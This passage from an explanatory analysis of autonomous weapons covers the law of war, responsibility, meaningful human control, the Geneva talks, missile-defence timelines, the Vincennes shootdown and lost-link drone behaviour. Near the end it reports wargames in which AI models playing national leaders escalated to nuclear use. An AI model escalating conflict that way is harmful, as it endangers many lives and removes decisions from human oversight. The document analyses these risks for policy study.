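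People can change status even faster. A soldier stops being a lawful target on surrendering or becoming too wounded or sick to fight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces would acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

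The legal case for having a person check the target just before the shot is strongest when the target is a human being or an ordinary vehicle, and weakest when it is an incoming missile. Armed forces have mostly respected that difference so far. The ICRC reports that they generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under supervision, but that these limits are loosening.

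### Who answers for a wrongful killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known moral argument in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He imagined a weapon that can choose its own targets and bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. This would be a war crime if a human pilot did it, so Sparrow asked who would be to blame.

Sparrow argued that using a weapon that chooses its own targets would be unethical, because armies can fight justly only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths they cause. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could pick the wrong target, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices reflect theirs. The commander sent it out but neither chose the target nor could have predicted the choice. The machine did choose, but punishing it makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility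 gap.

The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible for the bites even though they didn't choose the victim, and a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon has also risked other people's lives. Sparrow anticipated this reply, and he thought it would be unfair to blame the commander for the weapon's choices once they were truly its own.

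For the weapons that exist today, the reply seems mostly right. Whoever launches a Harpy knows it will dive on a radar, though not which one. The gap looks more real in criminal law, because courts usually convict people of war crimes only for intentional or reckless acts. A commander who used a well-tested drone carefully and mistakenly destroyed a flour truck would probably have committed no crime. Neither would a pilot who made the same honest mistake, and in both cases the state might still owe compensation. This gap existed before autonomous weapons, but they could widen it if more deaths are treated as malfunctions that nobody intended.

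Having a human in the loop does not automatically close the gap either, because a person with a few seconds to approve a box on a screen may take the blame for a decision the software effectively made.

### Dignity and accuracy

Another moral objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. Its supporters hold that no one should be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made a version of this argument in a 2013 report. A machine doesn't understand what death is, so the people it kills die because they matched a pattern, which on this view violates their dignity.

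War already kills many people whom nobody has considered as individuals. A gunner who fires at map coordinates, for example, does not know who is standing there. Sceptics ask why it is less dignified to be killed by a drone that recognised a uniform than by a shell that would have killed anybody in the field. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least understood that people might die and could have refused to fire, but the same is true of the commander who launched the drone.

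Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only weapons that kill people. It gives no reason to have a person approve shooting down a missile. Tanks and trucks are harder cases, since a weapon that targets the vehicle also kills the driver.

In contrast, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not fear for its life, so it can hold its fire until the target is clear, and it does not take revenge. If a machine did kill fewer civilians, requiring human approval would lead to more civilian deaths, and it is hard to see how that would respect anyone's dignity.

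Testers can count how often software recognises a tank, but it is far harder to test whether it recognises a frightened man trying to surrender in a way nobody planned for. An army with cheap, accurate weapons might also attack more often and so kill as many civilians as before. A military could keep a person approving every target and still gain some accuracy by having software block a shot when it detects civilians. However, the extra safeguard takes time, which may not be available in some battles.

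### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons often combine these concerns in a single standard, meaningful human control. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and by 2014 the term was central to the UN talks. It does not appear in the law of war, and governments and scholars have not agreed on a definition.

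A person can be in the loop without controlling anything. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) draws four conditions for control from the literature: the person must understand how the system is behaving, monitor it as it operates, be able to intervene if it errs, and answer for the outcome. A crew member who approves trucks as targets from a blurred picture, without knowing how the software picked them, is in the loop but fails the first condition. But if the monitoring and intervention conditions were applied strictly, they would rule out many ordinary missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

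The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a looser version in 2018, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions for weapons from it. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and the outcome must be traceable to someone who understood the system and knew they would answer for it.

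The drone might satisfy both conditions without anyone approving its targets if it reliably spares any truck that its commander would have spared, and if the commander knows how often it fails. But many lawyers doubt that anyone can build a drone that responds so well to a commander's reasons.

Liu and Xu note that the US government has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. Its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise. In practice, critics can use meaningful human control to object to a weapon because of what its operator could not see or stop, whereas a weapon can meet the American standard if the commander judged well before launching it.

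### What the public accepts

Public opinion has some legal relevance. Under the Martens clause, which goes back to an 1899 treaty, people remain protected by "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human rights groups have invoked the clause against autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause adds to the law, and the opinions measured by surveys may not be the same as public conscience.

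Jungherr and colleagues had the polling company Ipsos question 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They registered their hypotheses before the fieldwork and published the results in May. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses varied in whether they were lethal and in how much they left to the machine:

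| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

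People rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the autonomous lethal system got the lowest score in every country. But they did not reject it outright. Its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

Belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for all six uses together. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on military force. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with the overall score (−0.01). It did predict lower support for the autonomous lethal system alone, in an analysis the researchers had not registered in advance. The standardised coefficients in that analysis, which put predictors on a common scale, were −0.17 for principled opposition and 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits.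 Oddly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. They may think their country needs it because its rivals will have it, though the survey cannot show this.

The question about autonomous killing described a defence system, so respondents might have objected more to a drone that hunts for people. The "human in the loop" items described software that gives advice, which is quite different from a weapon that waits for approval to fire. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons. Still, it suggests that politicians who promise human control over killing share the public's view, and that a government that dropped the promise for defensive weapons might not lose much public support.

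### The Red Cross position

The ICRC (2021) proposed new law to address the legal and moral concerns. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings. It recommended that all other autonomous weapons be used only against objects that are military objectives by nature, within limits on area, duration and scale, and never where civilians are present. It also recommended that people supervise these weapons and be able to step in and switch them off.

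This does not require a person to approve every target. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles at sea could satisfy all of it, but the drone that hunts trucks could not, at least if it attacks ordinary trucks, because a truck is a military objective only while an army uses it.

### Ten years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 128-member treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The talks moved in 2017 to a formal group of governmental experts, which agreed on guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the group concluded that states should, where necessary, limit the targets, duration and scope of attacks with these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons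 systems*.

Later in 2023 the members told the group to draft elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let states work on a text without deciding whether it would bind them. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft from session to session. By March 2026 it called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. That wording omits the campaigners' word "meaningful" and differs slightly from the Pentagon's phrase.

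The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its report affirms that people must exercise control and judgment for the use of these weapons to comply with international law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts. The final version omits the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC had urged states to keep. It also refers only to the law of war, not international law more broadly, which excludes the human rights law that governs policing. Without the reference to ethics, the text offers little support for the dignity argument.

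Members differ even on what the affirmation of human control means. A UN transcript records Turkey's statement that the references to control and judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Washington prefers something like guidelines to a treaty because it thinks existing law already governs warfare, and that Russia, India and Turkey support that position. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

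More states now want a binding treaty. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But under the consensus rule, a majority cannot overrule the United States or Russia.

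The convention's members began their five-yearly review of the treaty on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

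Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. Campaigners accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate because states have now agreed to produce an instrument, not only elements of one. But the experts still have to settle whether the rules will be binding, and a single objection in 2028 could block them.

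Governments that lose patience with the current talks could negotiate a separate treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would let them adopt strict rules on human control without American or Russian consent. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one too.

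## How much time a person needs, and how much the battle allows

Britain objected that compulsory real-time supervision could hamper a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles. The strength of this objection depends on how many seconds a person needs to decide and how many an attack allows, both of which can be roughly estimated.

A person waiting for a light can press a button about a quarter of a second after it comes on, but approving a shot involves more steps. In an attack, a sensor has to detect something, and a computer has to track it long enough to work out its course. The warning then has to reach someone with authority to fire, who may be busy. That person has to understand what the object is, decide what to do about it and give an order, which has to reach a launcher.

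Understanding the situation often takes the longest, especially after hours with nothing to do. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes a US Army general who wanted to know how air-defence crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their job is "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, doubted that anyone could do this reliably.

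### A missile at the horizon

Suppose a warship's radar is 20 metres above the water and an anti-ship missile is flying toward it at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile for most of its flight. Radar waves bend slightly downward in the atmosphere, so a radar can detect things a little beyond the visible horizon, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With that adjustment, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 times the square root of the height in metres. The missile has a horizon too, and the radar can detect it once the two horizons meet:

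4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km

The missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in 28 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. Both speeds are realistic. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives about 1,100 km/h, just over 300 metres per second, for the cruise missiles that Yemen's Houthi movement fires at ships. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that the US Navy had tested its destroyers in 2017 against a series of supersonic targets skimming the sea.

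The crew does not get all of that time. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 km away, so that a gun can still fire at it if the interceptor misses. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second needs 5 seconds to travel that far, and the radar and launcher need another 8 seconds to confirm the track and respond. These are round numbers for illustration, since navies keep the real ones secret. People then have about 62 seconds to deal with the slower missile and about 10 for the faster one.

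Evidence on how long crews need is scarce. The best comes from the destroyer Carney, which spent months shooting down Houthi missiles and drones. Its captain, Jeremy Robertson, said an encounter with an anti-ship ballistic missile lasted "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, according to Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. A well-drilled crew can evidently do its part in that time, but Robertson credited "pre-planned responses", so his sailors had done much of the thinking beforehand.

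Under the same assumptions as before, the time a crew needs determines the fastest missile for which it can still approve the shot:

| Time the crew needs | Fastest missile |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | about 310 metres per second |
| 20 seconds | about 690 metres per second |
| 9 seconds | about 1,030 metres per second |

A crew that needs a full minute to be sure of a target therefore has barely enough time to stop a Houthi cruise missile. If the missile flew at about twice the speed of sound, the crew would have to decide in 20 seconds. If it flew faster than roughly 1,000 metres per second, even a crew as fast as the Carney's would not have enough time.

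The crew has even less time if they want to be able to fire again after a miss. If they need 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor has hit, they have about 50 seconds to approve the first shot at the slower missile. Against the faster one, they would have to launch the first interceptor while the missile was still 30 km away, before the radar could detect it. Time is also shorter when several missiles arrive together. If one officer has to judge four slow missiles in turn, the 62 seconds become about 15 seconds each.

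But navies can get more warning by putting radar on aircraft. A radar at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile about 235 km away, which gives 13 minutes' warning of the slower missile and almost 4 of the faster one. To intercept it that far out, the ship would need a weapon that can hit targets its own radar cannot detect. Even without one, the crew would have several minutes to work out what was coming. So whether there is time for a human decision depends partly on how much a navy spends on sensors.

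### Weapons that fire by themselves

Navies had to deal with this problem after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, and the Phalanx gun was one result. It can select targets, shoot at them and check whether it has destroyed them, all by itself, according to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021). It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so it has about 20 seconds of ammunition at that rate, and a false alarm could use up much of it.

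On 30 January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a nautical mile (1.85 km) of the ship, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The missile was then about six seconds away. An official would not explain why the crew had not used a longer-range weapon. When a missile is that close, a crew can do little more than have the gun ready and let it fire.

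Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives people a larger role. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how computers merge data from several sensors into one track, operators select a weapon, and the system calculates when to fire and where the interceptor will meet its target. Automation does much of the work so that a crew can respond within seconds.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, finds that time pressure can erase the difference between authorising each launch and supervising a system in automatic mode. An operator may formally have to approve a target, but if the machine has already identified it and only seconds remain, the operator has just a brief chance to reject it.

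Hawley says engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot operates in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting Iraqi ballistic missiles was too complex and fast for a person to approve each step.

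Hawley complains that the automatic mode is almost all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. In 2003, after a Patriot battery in Iraq had shot down a British Tornado jet, commanders tried to add a pause by keeping the launchers on standby. On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of radar interference. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

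After a pause had not worked, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of action. Fortunately, Iraq had no ballistic missiles left to fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the chance for meaningful oversight is largely fixed by the time a weapon enters service, and the Patriot seems to be a good example.

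Tanks have even less time than ships. Some carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and destroy it just before it hits. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, cites an estimate that a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one launched from within 10 metres. A person needs most of 300 milliseconds just to react to a light.

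All 17 models that SIPRI identified therefore carry out every step without human approval. The crew can override the system or switch it off, so they count as being on the loop, but they cannot stop any particular shot. Their real decision is when to turn it on, which could matter a great deal to any soldiers walking beside the tank.

The directive's exemption for supervised defences is based on cases like these. It is hard to argue that a crew should die while someone decides whether an object approaching at several hundred metres per second is a missile. It is harder to say what should happen when the object might be something else.

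### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people over the Persian Gulf. The ship had the Aegis system, but its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) reconstructs the last minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

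The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, the Stark, by mistake, so Rogers knew what could happen if he waited too long.

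| Time (GMT) | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | Radar detects the airliner, and a crew member labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 74 km | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 63 km | A crew member reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 52 km | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away, and an officer says it may be a commercial flight |
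| 06:52 | 37 km | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 29 km | The frigate Sides gives a last warning, and soon afterwards a crew member on the Vincennes reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 19 km | The Vincennes launches two missiles, which hit the airliner about 15 km from the ship |

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire, longer than in the missile example. But Rogers learned that the aircraft might be a threat only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. He spent most of that time on the speedboats, while one of his guns jammed and the ship heeled over in a sharp turn. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers had less than a minute to actually make the decision.

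Two errors contributed to the bad information the crew received in that minute. The F-14 report came from a military identification signal that the ship received only once. The operator had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member kept reporting that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although the tapes show that it climbed the whole way and his own display would have shown this. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to perceive what he expected an attacking fighter to do. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him.

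American commanders disagreed about how much this mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single piece of information would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was still approaching and ignoring warnings. Its pilots may never have known that the warnings were for them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* notes that they were probably listening to air traffic control, and that only one message, which the Sides sent 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough for them to recognise.

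The case supports automation only in part. The computer had the right altitude and the crew did not, and Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. But Aegis could not have recognised an airliner, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. A machine programmed to fire on any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 37 km would have fired more than a minute earlier than Rogers did.

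The Sides is a better comparison. Its captain saw much the same track from about 30 km away and judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was not emitting fighter radar signals. Some of his crew had identified it as a commercial flight. Both captains had the same few minutes, but the captain of the Sides could use them to think about the aircraft because he was not in a gun battle and it was not heading for him.

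The investigators were American officers judging their own side, without access to the airliner's flight recorder or other evidence from Iran. Their findings still embarrassed the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first told the public the aircraft was diving and outside its usual air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

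### Targets that can wait

Attackers have much less reason to hurry when the target is a bridge or a headquarters. They choose when to strike, usually after days of planning, and the target will probably still be there the next day. Checking for ten more minutes does almost no harm to the attack and may reveal that the headquarters has become a school. The missile defence example is therefore no reason to remove the person from planned strikes on fixed targets.

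Software could even improve the human check. A strike on a school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. Afterward, according to Bloomberg, some targeting experts hoped that software could compare planned targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A commander who orders hundreds of strikes a day may still leave the staff too little time for that review, but the commander can change the plan that causes the shortage.

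Moving targets fall somewhere in between. If the drone's camera covers 5 km of road and the truck is driving at 50 km/h, the crew has six minutes to find out what it is carrying. If they take too long, the truck gets away. That may be serious if it is taking shells to a gun battery, but it is a different sort of loss from losing a ship and its crew.

Sentry guns are defensive weapons, but their operators usually have time to decide. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, can reportedly detect a person up to 3 km away in daylight. Someone running at 5 metres per second would need ten minutes to reach it. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step of an attack by itself, but prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. SIPRI reports that DODAAM then offered three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. The customers apparently saw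 no need for the full autonomy they had paid for. According to the company, they all chose to keep a human in the loop, which means that an operator has to enter a password before the gun can fire.

### The argument from speed

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that attackers will soon have as little time to decide as defenders do. Suppose two armed drones detect each other at the same moment. One fires immediately, while the other waits ten seconds for a person to approve and is destroyed. The side that lost its drone must either accept such losses or give up human approval too. On this view, a human-in-the-loop requirement lasts only until one serious opponent drops it. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine contains a version of this argument, and missile defence officials have made it for years. *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes Vice Admiral Jon Hill, who directed the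 US Missile Defense Agency, as saying in 2019 that at today's speeds "there's no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence.

The argument that human approval takes too long is strongest for short duels. A tank shell crosses two kilometres in under two seconds, so a ten-second wait could easily decide which crew survives. In many attacks, though, approval takes up a small part of the total time. A drone that flies 20 km at 100 km/h takes 12 minutes to arrive, and ten seconds of approval add little more than 1 per cent. An army would save more time by finding targets sooner or moving its launchers closer. The person can also often decide while the drone is in flight.

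Speed also helps only if the machine shoots at the right things. If an enemy knows that a weapon fires immediately at anything matching a pattern, they can send decoys until the weapon runs out of ammunition. A person who pauses before firing may notice that the attack looks odd. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021) lists false data and the exploitation of predictable behaviour among the dangers that military systems face and nuclear power stations mostly do not, since power stations rarely have an enemy trying to make them fail.

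In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, Petrov was not in a battle, and his expectation about the size of a first strike gave him a reason, independent of the system, to doubt its warning. A fast automatic response would not have taken that reason into account.

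### When both sides use fast machines

If both sides remove the person, neither has a speed advantage any longer, and their machines may react to each other faster than their governments can find out what is happening. If one machine fires by mistake and the other side's machines return fire, a border incident could become a battle before either government contacts the other. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the name for this fear, "flash wars", which recalls the sudden stock market falls that automated trading can cause. Nobody can stop both armies the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

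*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, is the best-known study of the problem. In its wargame, players commanded a mixture of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show their resolve. A government can therefore threaten to withdraw human approval in a crisis, when that approval may be most needed.

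The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A ship that turns away slowly may be trying to avoid a fight, but a weapon that measures only distance and speed may treat it as a target still in range.

This was one exploratory game, and its designers had to decide how weapons that mostly did not exist would behave. It shows one way fast weapons could cause escalation, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is. Escalation is also a much greater worry with attacking weapons than with ship defences, because shooting down a missile at sea rarely provokes anyone further. Shooting down an airliner by mistake can, however.

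Most later wargames have instead tested what happens when AI models play national leaders. Kenneth Payne found that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his simulations. League and Dawson (2026) got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, which simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. Their AI players avoided war even after the researchers gave one side extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

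League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's set-up mattered. Their result still bears on the RAND game, because if the goals given to a machine can produce escalation, slowing the machine down may not prevent it. But players in a simulated crisis take turns and don't have to react within milliseconds, so RAND's finding about speed remains largely untested.

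Recent combat only partly tests the argument from speed. In the Red Sea, American crews with seconds to respond relied heavily on automation, and the Carney alone carried out 51 engagements in six months. This supports automatic help for defenders, but it does not show whether a human in the loop loses to a machine without one, because the Houthis had no fast autonomous force.

Ukraine is closer to such a contest, but the main pressure to remove the person there has come from Russian jamming, as Horowitz told Schneider. Drone pilots were quick enough to hit their targets, but their commands were not reaching the drones.

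## What a weapon may do when the radio link fails

A pilot who approves targets from 20 km away needs a two-way radio link to judge targets from the drone's video and send commands back. An army that promises to keep a human in the loop therefore has to decide what its drones should do when that link fails. Engineers call this lost-link behaviour and have to program it before launch.

### Why contact fails near the target

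Electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all break the radio link, as Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point out in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). Most of today's drones then crash or drift off course.

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so a drone twice as far away receives about a quarter of the power. Hills, buildings and trees also block the signal, as does the curve of the earth over a long enough distance. If a pilot's antenna stands 5 metres above flat ground and the drone is diving at a truck 20 km away, the ground blocks the signal once the drone is about 7 metres up, just before it hits. A row of 20-metre trees in front of the truck would break the link at a height of roughly 20 metres. A drone coming in at a shallow angle might then fly its last few seconds without contact.

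Jamming is deliberate radio noise that drowns out the pilot's commands or the drone's video. Armies tend to put jammers near what they want to protect, so as the drone approaches, the noise gets stronger and the pilot's signal gets weaker.

All these problems are therefore worst at the end of the flight, when the camera gives the best view of the truck and anyone standing next to it.

### Return, wait, continue or search

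If the crew loses contact with a drone over the road, the drone can do one of four things:

| Lost-link behaviour | What the drone does | Who chooses the target | Category in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or land | Leaves without attacking | Nobody, as there is no attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Wait | Circles until contact returns | The crew, once contact returns | Semi-autonomous |
| Continue | Attacks the truck the crew approved earlier | The crew | Semi-autonomous |
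| Search | Looks for a truck and attacks it | The drone | Autonomous |

Returning to base is the safest behaviour for people on the ground, but it gives the enemy an easy way to stop an attack, because anyone with a jammer can make the drone turn back. The drone also has to find its way back without its pilot. If it lands in enemy territory, the enemy could capture a working drone and its missile.

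Waiting for the link to return suits short interruptions. When the picture comes back, the crew has to check that the truck on the screen is the one they were watching. A ground robot that loses contact can stop, but a drone has to keep flying, which drains its battery and gives enemy gunners time to aim. Engineers therefore have to combine waiting with another behaviour for when the battery runs low.

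The drone can continue its attack only if the crew approved the truck as a target before losing contact. It then works like a homing missile, so a human is in the loop even though nobody can call off the attack. Being unable to cancel matters little if the target is a bridge. But the truck might stop beside a clinic after the link fails, and a crew who could see this might have a legal duty to cancel. The software could also lose track of the truck behind some trees and start following a different one.

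Searching for targets makes the drone an autonomous weapon. Nobody can intervene while the link is down, so it cannot qualify for the directive's exemptions for supervised defences. The drone remains semi-autonomous only if it searches for targets the crew had already selected. If the crew had selected "the four trucks that left the depot at noon", the drone could look for those four, but it would have to tell them from every other truck on the road, which would be hard from the air.

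Searching also changes the effect of jamming. A soldier who jams an ordinary piloted drone usually makes everyone nearby safer. If the drone responds by searching for a target, the jamming may save an army truck but lead the drone to attack a farmer driving a similar one.

A drone's category depends on everything its makers program it to do. A drone that loses contact, waits two minutes and then flies home is semi-autonomous. If engineers add a setting that makes it search for targets instead, and the military intends to use that setting, the drone is an autonomous weapon even if it rarely loses contact. It would also have to break off its search at the limits of time and area its commander intended, because no operator could extend them with the link down.

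### The sentence the Pentagon dropped

The 2012 edition of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, with communications "degraded or lost", they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Such a weapon could return, wait or continue, but could not search for new targets to attack. The Department of Defense left the sentence setting this rule out of the 2023 edition, and the new text gives no reason.

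This did not make it easy to field a drone that searches for its own targets. Such a drone is autonomous whether it picks targets from launch or only after losing contact, so it would normally still need approval from the three senior officials. The Department of Defense also narrowed the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons to those with no mode in which users intend them to work autonomously. The officials who rewrote the directive may have thought this made the old sentence redundant.

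The old sentence only set a condition for skipping the senior review, so an armed service that wanted a drone that searches for targets could still ask for approval, as it can today.

The omission probably matters more for mistakes. The old sentence was about what the weapon does after losing contact, whereas the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users intend. Suppose a drone's crew approves a truck as a target, the link fails, the truck drives under a bridge, and the software follows a different truck out the other side. The 2012 edition arguably required engineers to prevent exactly this. Under the 2023 edition, the drone is still semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to switch trucks. Its mistake is an unintended engagement, and testers must make sure such mistakes are acceptably rare.

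The difference is limited, since the 2012 edition also had general rules about minimising failures. But a specific rule is easier to test. Testers can cut the link a hundred times and count how often the drone attacks a new target. The old rule required that count to be zero, while the new edition leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

Lost contact is also a problem for the guns that defend uncrewed boats. The department exempted these guns from senior review in 2023, on the condition that an operator can step in, but the operator is not on the boat and can't step in if jamming cuts the link. The directive also requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement even when the weapon fails, and it counts jamming as a failure. Under a strict reading, the gun should stop firing when the link goes down, which would let an enemy jam the boat and then sink it. A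 navy that wanted the gun to keep firing might argue that the operator only needs to be able to intervene under normal conditions. The 2012 sentence would not have settled the matter, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons.

### Keeping the link, or needing it less

The directive does not bind Ukraine or Russia, which have faced the problem on a far larger scale than the United States. Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to Bondar and Mande, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. A strike by one small piloted drone can take three to six people, and their work is wasted if the signal fails at the end.

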